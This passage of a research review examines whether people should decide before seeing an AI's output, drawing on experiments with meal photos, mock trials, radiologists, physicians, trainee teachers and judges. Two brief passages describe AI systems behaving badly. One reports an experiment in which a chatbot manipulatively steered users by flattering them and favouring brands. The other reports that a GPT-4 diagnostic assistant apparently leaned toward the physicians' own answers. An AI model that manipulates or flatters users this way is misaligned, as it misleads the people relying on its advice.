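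Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also had people decide first in a 2019 experiment, which Agudo and colleagues describe. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, saw a computer program's prediction and its accuracy rate of 68%, and then predicted again. They changed their answer in only a minority of cases. Agudo and colleagues suspect that showing the program's prediction late contributed to this, and the disclosed error rate of 32% may have contributed too. Results from a group that decides first can't show on their own what people would have done if they had seen the prediction first. If the minority is a share of all cases, the total includes cases where people already agreed with the program and had no reason to change, so the switch rate among those who disagreed could have been much higher.

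### The meal experiment

In the experiment that made cognitive forcing popular among designers of AI systems, Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals. For each meal, people picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions, and the researchers set it to identify the main carbohydrate source correctly 75% of the time. Otherwise, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another. For a plate of rice, fish and vegetables, for example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the vegetables.

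Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note about the AI's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs. They either made a first decision that they could revise after seeing the suggestion, had to press a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Another group worked without AI.

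| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on both choices when it was wrong | not applicable | 30% | 26% |

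On questions where the AI was wrong, nearly half of the answers were right without AI, but fewer than one in ten were right with AI and ordinary explanations, a drop of 41 percentage points. Forcing reduced that drop by 19 points, so even people in the forcing designs would have done much better on these questions without AI.

The fall from 64% to 48% supports the claim about overreliance, but it concerns the choice of ingredient. For the whole decision, which includes the replacement, the fall from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant. People in the forcing designs got the whole decision right more often, but still only 9% of the time, and most of their remaining answers were their own mistakes rather than the AI's.

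None of the forcing figures measures the effect of deciding first alone. Buçinca and colleagues analysed the three designs together, then compared them with one another and found no significant differences. This doesn't show that the designs worked equally well. The analysis of wrong suggestions covers 663 decisions, three from each person in each design they used, or about 44 people per design. With groups that small, the experiment could have missed a substantial difference between writing down an answer first and waiting half a minute, so deciding first might have produced most of the improvement or hardly any of it.

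Later papers have described the pooled result as if it came from the first decision alone. Agudo and colleagues, for example, describe the experiment as showing that participants performed better when they gave their judgement before seeing the wrong suggestion. An organisation can't use the pooled result to choose between a first decision, a delay and a button.

### The price when the algorithm is right

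Forcing makes people less willing to follow the output, and most outputs may be correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise this objection to the meal experiment, arguing that forcing also lowered reliance on correct suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues give no separate figure for questions where the AI was right, but their other figures imply one. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the scored questions, so:

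accuracy when the AI is right = (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy when the AI is wrong) / 0.75

- Ordinary explanations: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 72%
- Forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 67%

These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, each with a standard error of about two points. They still show how forcing could help so much when the AI was wrong and leave overall accuracy about the same. In a set of 12 questions, a gain of 19 points on the three where the AI's suggestion was wrong adds 0.57 of a correct answer, while a loss of 5 points on the nine where it was right removes 0.45.

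If people always responded this way, forcing would raise accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, it would lower accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points. People would probably behave differently with a more reliable system, so 21% isn't a reliable threshold. But any forcing step that makes people generally more reluctant to accept outputs will help less as the algorithm improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to reject by mistake.

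An office that considers wrongful investigations much worse than missed ones might accept that loss. It should say so, because most readers will take "fewer people followed wrong outputs" to mean that decisions got better. In the meal experiment, accepting every suggestion would have identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, compared with the 57% that people achieved with forcing, but it would also have counted as overreliance every time the AI was wrong.

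### What happened to the first judgement

In two experiments published in 2024, Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people make their own judgement before or after seeing an AI's assessment. Participants read witness statements about a defendant and judged how likely he was to be guilty, with help from a fictitious AI. The judge-first group gave their own judgement, then saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or modify it. The AI-first group confirmed or modified the AI's assessment, then gave their own judgement when the assessment was no longer on screen.

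The first experiment had 150 participants from Spain and three cases, and the AI was wrong in the last one. The second had 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them. For the second experiment, the researchers chose statements that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence, so that careful readers could catch the AI's mistakes on their own.

| Cases in which the AI was wrong | Judge-first group | AI-first group |
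|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: own judgement correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Experiment 1: correct when confirming or modifying the AI's answer | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Experiment 2: own rating of guilt (0 to 100) when statements pointed to innocence | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Experiment 2: own rating of guilt when statements pointed to guilt | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Experiment 2: correct in all three cases when confirming or modifying | 31.3% | 29.5% |
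| Experiment 2: adopted a wrong AI answer at least once | 21.1% | 24.2% |

The large differences are all in people's own judgements. The judge-first group gave theirs before seeing the AI's mistake and the AI-first group gave theirs afterwards, so the comparison shows that a wrong output makes later judgements worse, even when it is no longer on screen. In the second experiment, the wrong output pulled ratings about ten points towards the AI's answer.

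When both groups could see the AI's answer, the advantage of judging first mostly disappeared. The difference was 9 percentage points in the first experiment (95% confidence interval about −7 to 25) and under 2 points in the second (about −10 to 13). Neither experiment shows a benefit from judging first, though both were too small to rule out a moderate one.

The AI-first group gave another judgement afterwards, so this isn't quite a comparison of final decisions. In the first experiment, both groups used the same three-level scale throughout, so their last answers can be compared. At the end, 43.2% of the judge-first group and 36.8% of the AI-first group were right. Chance could easily produce that difference too.

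In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people in the judge-first group were right before they saw the AI's wrong assessment, and 32 were right afterwards. Only 10 ended up with the AI's answer. The scale offered only a high, medium or low probability of guilt, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". Many people who had read the evidence correctly apparently lost the confidence to contradict the AI without adopting its answer.

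Moving to the middle isn't necessarily unreasonable. The AI had been right in both earlier cases, and nobody had told participants how accurate it was. Someone who thinks the AI is about as reliable as she is has no reason to favour either answer when they disagree. This justification is weaker in the second experiment, because the statements were so clear. An office with a yes-or-no form would miss the shift, because an officer who goes from "clearly nothing wrong here" to "I'm not sure" may still enter "don't investigate". Only her confidence rating would show that the output had affected her judgement.

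In the first experiment, 63.2% of the AI-first group correctly judged both cases where the AI was right, compared with 35.1% of the judge-first group, who hadn't yet seen the AI's answers. In the second experiment, which had more cases and a finer scale, the groups did not differ significantly on correct outputs. The difference in the first experiment may have been partly due to the coarse scale and the small number of cases.

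Agudo and colleagues still recommend that people judge first, though they acknowledge that an AI's errors are very likely to compromise the final decision even after an accurate first judgement. They suggest using the AI as a second opinion to warn of human mistakes, with a third party resolving disagreements. Their results support this arrangement more directly than they support asking the same person to decide twice. If people go wrong when they see the incorrect output, letting them make the final decision after seeing it doesn't solve the problem.

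Recording people's first decisions is useful for testing human review, even if it does nothing to stop their decisions from getting worse after they see the AI's output. About two thirds of people got the difficult case right before seeing the AI's output. Had everyone seen it first, the researchers would have found about a third getting the case right and might have concluded that the evidence was too hard for most people. An organisation that finds a similar drop knows that its assessors can make better decisions than they are making.

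### Forcing steps that failed

*Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tested three forcing interventions in a 373-person study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions. None of them reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. According to *AI Watchdog*, the interventions failed particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

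This failure is important because the task is much closer to real decisions about people than judging a plate of food is, and because the error is harder to spot. A person who looks at the plate again can see the rice that the AI missed. But if a recommendation system tends to overstate the danger posed by one group of patients, each recommendation may look plausible on its own, and the assessor may share the prejudice behind it. Spending more time on one file won't reveal a pattern that exists only across hundreds of files. Deciding first wouldn't help much either if the assessor already had the same bias, because her answer would match the algorithm's and the case would count as agreement.

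A chatbot experiment in *AI Watchdog* also found no clear benefit from forcing. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them manipulatively, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without a warning, people went along with 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, the forcing step, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the result with no warning or with the plain warning. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the written response made things worse. Each group had only about 30 people.

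That experiment is evidence against the assumption that more effort means more protection, but it didn't test deciding first, because nobody had to choose before seeing the chatbot's recommendation. A person can type a sentence just to get rid of a prompt, as an officer can click "investigate" just to get to the score. In *AI Watchdog*, people also rarely flagged manipulation, even when the warning had changed their choices, so asking assessors whether a step has made them more critical may miss its effect in either direction.

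*Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles language models play in human decisions, briefly mentions research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and connects this with alert fatigue among physicians. The mechanism is plausible. A doctor who has to dismiss forty prompts a day learns to dismiss them without reading, and might do the same with a screen that asks for her first opinion. Most experiments last less than an hour, too short for that habit to form.

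### Satisfaction and the taste for effort

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people liked the most effective designs least, but the differences between the groups were small. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in the AI averaged 3.91 with ordinary explanations and 3.72 with forcing, and desire to use the system frequently averaged 3.78 and 3.62, respectively. Neither difference was significant. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95, against 2.64 for ordinary explanations), but they found the task itself no harder (2.84 against 2.86).

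The evidence for a trade-off comes more from correlations. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong. This could happen even if the design didn't affect anyone's opinion, because trusting people tend to follow suggestions, including bad ones. So the experiment gives more reason to expect mild irritation than strong resistance from staff. It lasted about 15 minutes, though, and a benefits officer would have to do the extra step in every file for years.

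Participants who worked without AI rated the task harder (3.66) and were less keen to use the system again (3.13) than those in any of the aided designs. An office that runs an unaided batch can expect some complaints from people who are used to the score, but these complaints aren't evidence that they can't do the work.

Buçinca and colleagues also examined whether forcing helps everyone equally. They used a four-item questionnaire to measure participants' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split them into two groups at the median score.

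| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition: ordinary → forcing | Low need for cognition: ordinary → forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |

The researchers concluded that forcing benefited people with a high need for cognition more, and might therefore widen the gap between them and people with a low need for cognition. On the whole decision, the improvement was significant only for the high group, but that difference in significance doesn't prove that forcing helped one group more than the other. On the choice of ingredient, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts, 21 and 17 points.

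With ordinary explanations, people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's wrong suggestions 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people who don't, which is also odd if lazy thinking causes overreliance. Those who don't enjoy thinking made more mistakes of their own instead, which left fewer cases in which they could copy the AI's. Some of the apparent extra benefit of forcing for people who enjoy thinking may therefore come from their higher starting rate. They also disliked forcing more. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while the other group's ratings did not change significantly.

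Results from other tasks are mixed. In the psychiatric experiment, forcing failed particularly among people low in need for cognition, which is consistent with the meal experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the trait to change how much explanations helped people with the hardest mazes, but found no such effect. They did find one in medium-difficulty mazes, where explanations made less difference to people who enjoy thinking, but they hadn't planned that analysis. A manager would do better to compare each officer's decisions when she decides first with those when she sees the algorithm's output first than to predict her response from a questionnaire.

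### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer an explanation that depends less on personality. They argue that people weigh, not always consciously, the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. Relying on the AI takes almost no effort, so people do it when checking is laborious or a correct answer benefits them little. On this account, overreliance is a choice that depends on circumstances, and a forcing function is one way to change how much effort each option takes.

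The experiments used mazes with four possible exits and an AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. In the first study, some people saw only the exit it recommended, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people followed a wrong recommendation. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids, people who saw the path followed wrong recommendations less often. Checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is much less tedious than solving a maze of that size alone.

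The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by giving some people the path as written directions, such as "left, left, up", which they had to trace themselves. These people followed wrong recommendations more often than people who saw the highlighted path. In an easier version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. In a further study with 114 people, the researchers paid either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and people followed fewer wrong recommendations when the payment was 50 cents.

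These results make it harder to treat overreliance as an unavoidable result of fast thinking. Similar people using similar AI checked its answers more when checking took little effort or was rewarded. But mazes are unusually favourable to the theory because the explanation lets people verify the answer completely. If a benefits algorithm's explanation shows that two changes of address raised a household's score, an officer can confirm both moves and still not know whether the household is committing fraud.

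The theory helps explain both the benefit and the limits of deciding first. Hiding the score keeps the officer from simply agreeing with it, but only until she enters her first answer. If the score then contradicts her, she has to weigh accepting it in a second against spending another ten minutes finding out which answer is right. Writing down a reason for her first decision makes that check faster, because she can return to the passage that convinced her instead of rereading everything.

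The effort-saving explanation fits less well with the witness statements. People in Agudo and colleagues' judge-first group had already read the evidence, and many had reached the right answer, so they had little effort left to save, yet they still changed their minds. They may have treated the AI as a colleague whose disagreement was evidence, or they may have wanted to avoid being wrong alone. Making checking easier would not necessarily help with either. To protect a correct first answer from that kind of doubt, an office would have to tell its officers how often the algorithm is wrong in similar cases, or have someone else settle the disagreement.

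## Tests with professionals in clinics, courts and public offices

Most participants in those experiments had never done the work, such as deciding whether to release a defendant, and nobody would hold them accountable for their answers. A professional has better grounds for her first answer than an online worker does, but she may also be more reluctant to change it.

### Veterinary radiologists who read first

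Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two ways of showing AI predictions to 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's predictions together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional reading before revealing the predictions, and could then revise it. A red triangle marked every finding for which the AI's confidence was at least 60%. The reference answers were the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had read the same images earlier.

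The final readings matched the AI on 91% of findings when radiologists saw its predictions from the start, and on 89% when they read first. The AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who marked nothing would also have matched it 89% of the time. The flagged findings are therefore more informative. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked 71% of them as present, compared with 65% for those who read first, a difference of about nine findings out of some 145 flags over 40 images.

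The flags' influence is clearest near the 60% line. A finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%, but only the first gets a red triangle. Crossing the line raised the chance that a radiologist would mark the finding by an estimated 24 percentage points in the group that saw the AI from the start, and by 11 points in the group that read first. The flag can't explain much of the 11 points, because those radiologists made nearly all their decisions before they saw it. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the flag's effect than the 24 points.

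Reading first made radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, reading first lowered their accuracy from 96% to 94% when the AI was right and raised it from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong. Taken at face value, those figures mean that reading first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The estimates are too uncertain to use a third as a threshold, but the trade-off resembles the one in the meal experiment.

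For findings that needed immediate care, radiologists marked 67% of the algorithm's flags when they saw them from the start and 65% when they read the image first, so the order hardly mattered. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Professionals may check more carefully when a mistake would be dangerous, though Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

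The radiologists who read first almost never changed their minds. Of 10,560 findings, they revised 70, and 65 of those revisions brought them into line with the AI. Their switch rate was about 5%, far from the 75% in the benefits office's invented test. Whether they were right to hold on depends on how often the AI was right when they disagreed with it. The AI's accuracy was 94%, theirs was 90%, and they still disagreed on 11% of findings at the end, so the formula for disagreements gives the AI a share of

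0.5 + (0.94 − 0.90) / (2 × 0.11) = 68%

By the panel's standard, the radiologists were wrong in about two thirds of the disagreements they maintained. Some of their answers may be defensible, because the researchers deliberately chose images on which the panel members had disagreed. Even so, these experienced radiologists would have come closer to the panel's consensus by copying the AI.

Fogliato and colleagues also asked the radiologists whether they wanted a colleague's opinion on each finding. When radiologists marked a finding the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's output from the start wanted a second opinion in 11% of cases, compared with 6% for those who had read the images first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. The researchers suggest that people who saw the output from the start took the AI's advice more seriously. That would fit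 the low switch rate, but the study had few radiologists and standard errors of 3 to 7 points, so both gaps could easily be due to chance.

The effect on confidence is also unclear. Both groups of radiologists gave about the same estimates of how likely a finding was. In the final survey, however, those who had read the images first rated the AI 3.0 out of 7 for increasing their confidence, compared with 4.3 in the other group. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, against 36% in the other group, perhaps because a prediction that arrives after a radiologist has finished a case can only confirm her answer or make more work.

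### How a first answer becomes an anchor

A 5% switch rate could come from distrust of the machine or from attachment to one's own answer. Psychologists show this attachment even when no machine is involved. Neal, MacLean and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmatory Information Seeking Is Robust in Psychologists' Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 149 licensed psychologists a written case and had them rank four possible diagnoses. The psychologists could then see either information that would support their leading diagnosis or information that would count against it, and 92% chose the supporting information. In a second study, 131 psychologists made three such choices in a row. The share choosing supporting information was 90% the first time, 84% the second and 77% the third.

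The psychologists had about 20 years of experience on average, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. The researchers measured what people wanted to read next, not whether their final diagnosis was correct, so the psychologists may have been right. The same habit would still weaken the second half of decision-first review. Suppose the benefits officer enters "don't investigate" and then sees a score of 87. If she reopens the file to look for the documents that reassured her the first time, she will find them, and she may never look at whatever raised the score.

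Neal and colleagues recommend that psychologists write down evidence for and against each part of a decision. The benefits office could ask for one fact supporting the decision and one against it in the first entry. An officer who has already noted that the household's two moves looked odd has less to defend when the score conflicts with her decision. This precaution is sensible, but the experiments with psychologists didn't test whether it works.

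People's own answers also affect how much they trust the algorithm. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations about triage more, and accepted them more readily, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. That is reasonable up to a point, since two independent opinions that agree are more likely to be right than one. But when the officer and the algorithm make the same mistake, as they did in 30 of the 400 test files, deciding first may do harm, because the algorithm seems to confirm her error independently. Over time, she could come to trust an algorithm mainly because it makes the same mistakes she does.

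Researchers can separate attachment to a first answer from distrust of the algorithm by keeping the advice the same and changing its label. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) used this design with 372 primary care physicians in Denmark. The physicians made decisions about patients with possible urinary tract infections, received a diagnostic signal, and decided again. The experiment randomly presented the signal as an AI prediction or as an ordinary dipstick result, with the same accuracy. If physicians change their decisions less for the AI than for the dipstick, they distrust the AI. If they barely change them for either, they are probably attached to their first answer. An office could run a similar test by presenting the same second opinion as a colleague's or as the algorithm's, provided it told its staff afterwards.

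### What the doctors knew that the model did not

Keeping a first answer makes more sense when it rests on information that the algorithm lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the value of such information. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients with an AI's predictions, the patient's history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained only on images. Five chest specialists assessed every patient to provide the reference answers.

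A patient's history can change what an image means. A cloudy patch on a lung may be pus, fluid or blood. If the notes mention a persistent cough, pneumonia becomes more likely, and without a cough the radiologist has more reason to worry about cancer. Radiologists' probability estimates improved slightly, coming 4% closer to the reference answers, when they had the history, which the AI didn't have.

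Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions did influence the radiologists, reducing the distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. They helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made the radiologists worse when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain themselves and harmed those who had been confident, and mostly right, that nothing was wrong.

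Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists combined the two opinions. It works with odds, so a 20% probability becomes 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Leaving aside a constant, their best-fitting version is

log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.87 × log(odds from own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more often it gives such a prediction for patients with the condition than for patients without it. Someone who took full account of both opinions would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own reading almost full weight and the AI's evidence about a quarter of full weight. The researchers call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect", the reverse of automation bias.

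Their other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, when the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI then gives a prediction that is ten times as common among patients who have the condition as among those who don't. With the weights in the model, she raises her estimate to about 35%. That is much too low if the prediction is completely new evidence, which would justify 71%. But she may already have noticed most of what the AI picked up. If the prediction is only twice as common once we allow for what she saw, 35% is about right, because the correct estimate is 33%. If the prediction adds nothing, 35% is too high, and she should have stayed at 20%.

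Radiologists can even adjust their estimates in the wrong direction after seeing an AI's prediction. Suppose a condition is rare, a radiologist sees a shadow that makes her 60% sure of it, and the AI puts the chance at 40%. The AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account and is lower than hers, so it should make her less sure. But 40% is far above the average patient's risk, and if she treats it as another warning sign, she becomes more sure. The researchers estimate that radiologists adjusted in the wrong direction in about 21% of assessments, where the AI made them less accurate. In another 25%, they adjusted in the right direction but not too far, and the AI made them considerably more accurate. Across all cases, the gains and losses cancelled out.

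The benefits officer faces this problem whenever she and the algorithm use the same facts. If she has already considered the two changes of address, a score of 87 based on those moves should hardly affect her judgment. If the score is based on payroll data she can't see, it should affect her judgment a lot. She can't tell which it is from the score alone. With decision-first review, the office could list her own reasons beside the algorithm's main factors so she can see how much they overlap.

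In one of the experiment's three designs, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then read them again with it. In another, 33 radiologists read each patient's X-ray four times, at least two weeks apart. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order affected the quality of the readings, though the experiment did not directly test the order of work. They also found that an AI prediction shown in one session did not affect readings in a later one. That is somewhat reassuring for an office that reuses its own files for a test, though a family's story is probably easier to remember than a chest X-ray.

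### Doctors who see the AI before or after their own diagnosis

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports a more direct comparison from a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. They had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for diagnosis. One group of 27 could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, using ordinary medical references. They then gave the case and their answers to the AI, which produced its own analysis and a summary of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

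| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' own first answers | 75% |
| After seeing the AI's second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians who used the AI from the start | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance (95% confidence interval about −2 to 8). On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the score that matter most to a patient, physicians who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it's modest evidence in favour of seeing the AI first. The AI outscored most physicians, so anything that led them to take more of its advice was likely to help.

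Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians were willing to revise their answers. Their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the second opinion and fell in 12. Some of the difference may be due to the form of the answer. A physician can add the AI's suggested blood test to her plan without admitting that she was wrong, whereas a radiologist who has marked a finding as absent has to reverse her answer to agree with an AI that marked it as present.

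The trial also exposed a problem that a fixed risk score doesn't have. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it received both in the same message. From the transcripts, they suspected that its analysis leaned towards what the physician had written. If so, some of the agreement between them came from the physician's influence on the AI. An organisation that tests decision-first review with a language model should therefore generate and store the model's output before the system receives the assessor's answer. Otherwise it can't calculate a meaningful unaided disagreement rate.

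Other clinical evidence doesn't settle which order is better. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports similar gains in accuracy whether physicians consulted an AI called PULSE after making their own diagnosis or worked alongside it. But the physicians who diagnosed first ended up closer to the AI, the opposite of the result for the veterinary radiologists. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than in a "sequential hand-off". That term may also cover cases where the AI reads first and passes the case on, so the finding is weak evidence against deciding first.

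The best result for deciding first comes from education, in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to judge classroom scenarios before seeing an AI recommendation, after seeing it, or without any AI. They chose a teaching plan and the reason for it, and an answer counted as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choice. Half the recommendations were plausible but wrong. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished her work, and the misleading recommendation treated her silence as a lack of interest.

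When the advice was misleading, trainees who had judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer (interval 1.4 to 2.6) compared with those who saw the advice first. If 40% of the advice-first group had been right, about 56% of the judge-first group would have been. Trainees who judged first were also much less likely to copy the whole recommendation. The advice-first group could also review their answers, so a second look alone doesn't explain the difference. When the advice was good, trainees who judged first had slightly lower odds of a correct answer, but the interval ran from 40% lower to 13% higher, so judging first may have reduced accuracy substantially or not at all.

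This is stronger evidence of protection than Agudo and colleagues found in their mock trials, where the advantage of judging first mostly disappeared once people saw the AI's answer. Yan's participants had to commit to a reason as well as a decision, which may have made them less likely to change their first answer, but the experiment didn't test that separately. The participants were also still students, and the advice they saw was wrong half the time, which is rare in practice.

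### Teachers, judges and the direction of the error

In public offices, many outputs are judgments about a person, and it may matter whether a mistaken judgment is too harsh or too lenient. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, that was randomly attributed to a person or an AI. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. They were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand when it was attributed to an AI.

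*The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a summary of the experiment, reports results for a harsh and a lenient version. In the harsh version, the work deserved 8 out of 10 and the proposed score was 5. The teachers' own grades ended up 22% further from the correct grade when they thought an algorithm had proposed the score. In the lenient version, the work deserved 2 and the proposed score was again 5, but attributing it to an algorithm made no measurable difference. On average, the teachers disapproved of letting AI grade students.

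*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* also found that younger, better educated and more technologically confident teachers were especially prone to accept the harsh grades. An office therefore shouldn't assume that its most capable staff need the least testing. All the teachers saw the score before they graded, so the experiment can't show whether grading first would have protected the students. But it gives the benefits office a reason to report switches towards "investigate" separately from switches towards "don't investigate", because officers with an overall switch rate of 75% could be resisting low scores and accepting nearly every high one.

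Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment tools in criminal courts, mostly in the United States, and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges seem to override them often, whereas the override rate reported for RisCanvi is a few per cent. The researchers add that there is little evidence on when those overrides make decisions better or worse.

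Overriding such a tool may be reasonable. The review cites studies of six pretrial tools whose accuracy, measured by AUC, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Given a random pair of defendants, one who reoffends and one who doesn't, a tool with an AUC of 0.7 rates the first as higher risk 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Judges also see things that the tool doesn't record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention useful cues, such as a gang tattoo, and noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue.

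Judges, like the prison staff who use RisCanvi, can accept a prediction and still depart from what it seems to recommend. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises research by Stevenson and Doleac on felony sentencing in Virginia. Higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Judges also used the scores less over time, and the tool didn't bring the public safety gains its designers had expected. The paper also describes a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues, in which giving judges the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, had little overall effect on their decisions.

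The leniency towards young people shows why comparing sentences with scores isn't enough. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think his age calls for a shorter sentence. In a decision-first test, the judge should record her own estimate of the risk as well as the sentence she would give. If only the sentence differs from what the score suggests, she is applying a legal or moral judgement that the tool was never meant to make. A benefits officer makes a similar judgement when he thinks fraud is likely but the sum is too small to justify an investigation.

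### What the extra step costs

Deciding first has added little time in experiments where professionals read the whole case anyway. The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per image on average in both groups, although their times varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who diagnosed first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who used the AI from the start. The 57-second (9%) difference could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds (15%) and was statistically significant.

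Showing professionals the output from the start doesn't necessarily save time. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment took about 4% longer when they could see the AI's predictions. An organisation that expects people to examine each case fully therefore loses little time by having them decide first. Staff may still feel that the AI speeds up their work less when they decide first. The veterinary radiologists who read first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 in the other group, even though both groups took about the same time.

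Deciding first adds much more time where assessors now use the output to avoid reading the file. Suppose the benefits officer needs 20 minutes to read a file and record a first decision, and one more minute to reconsider it after seeing the score. The table shows how much time this adds, depending on how long she now spends on a file when the score comes first.

| Time per file now | Extra time for 100 files | Extra time if she decides first on one file in 20 |
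|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 18 hours 20 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 31 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes |

Deciding on every file before seeing the algorithm's output would add less than two hours a month for an officer who already reads each file properly, but most of a working week for one who spends two minutes on a file. So if a manager finds that decision-first review takes too much time, that suggests her staff aren't reviewing files thoroughly now. She can still test it on a sample of files.

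An extra minute also matters more when cases are short. It adds 5% to a 20-minute benefits file but more than a third to a chest X-ray that takes under three minutes. Agarwal and colleagues paid about $10 per patient, or $3.60 a minute, so an extra minute on every X-ray would soon become expensive for a hospital that reads thousands.

Deciding first on every case is therefore most practical where a professional has to form a complete opinion anyway, as in a psychological evaluation, a parole report or a biopsy. Pathologists using Paige Prostate, software that helps find cancer in prostate biopsies, reportedly classify each slide before they see the software's finding. If so, their ordinary reading serves as the first decision, and the only added work is a second look at the slides where the software has found something.

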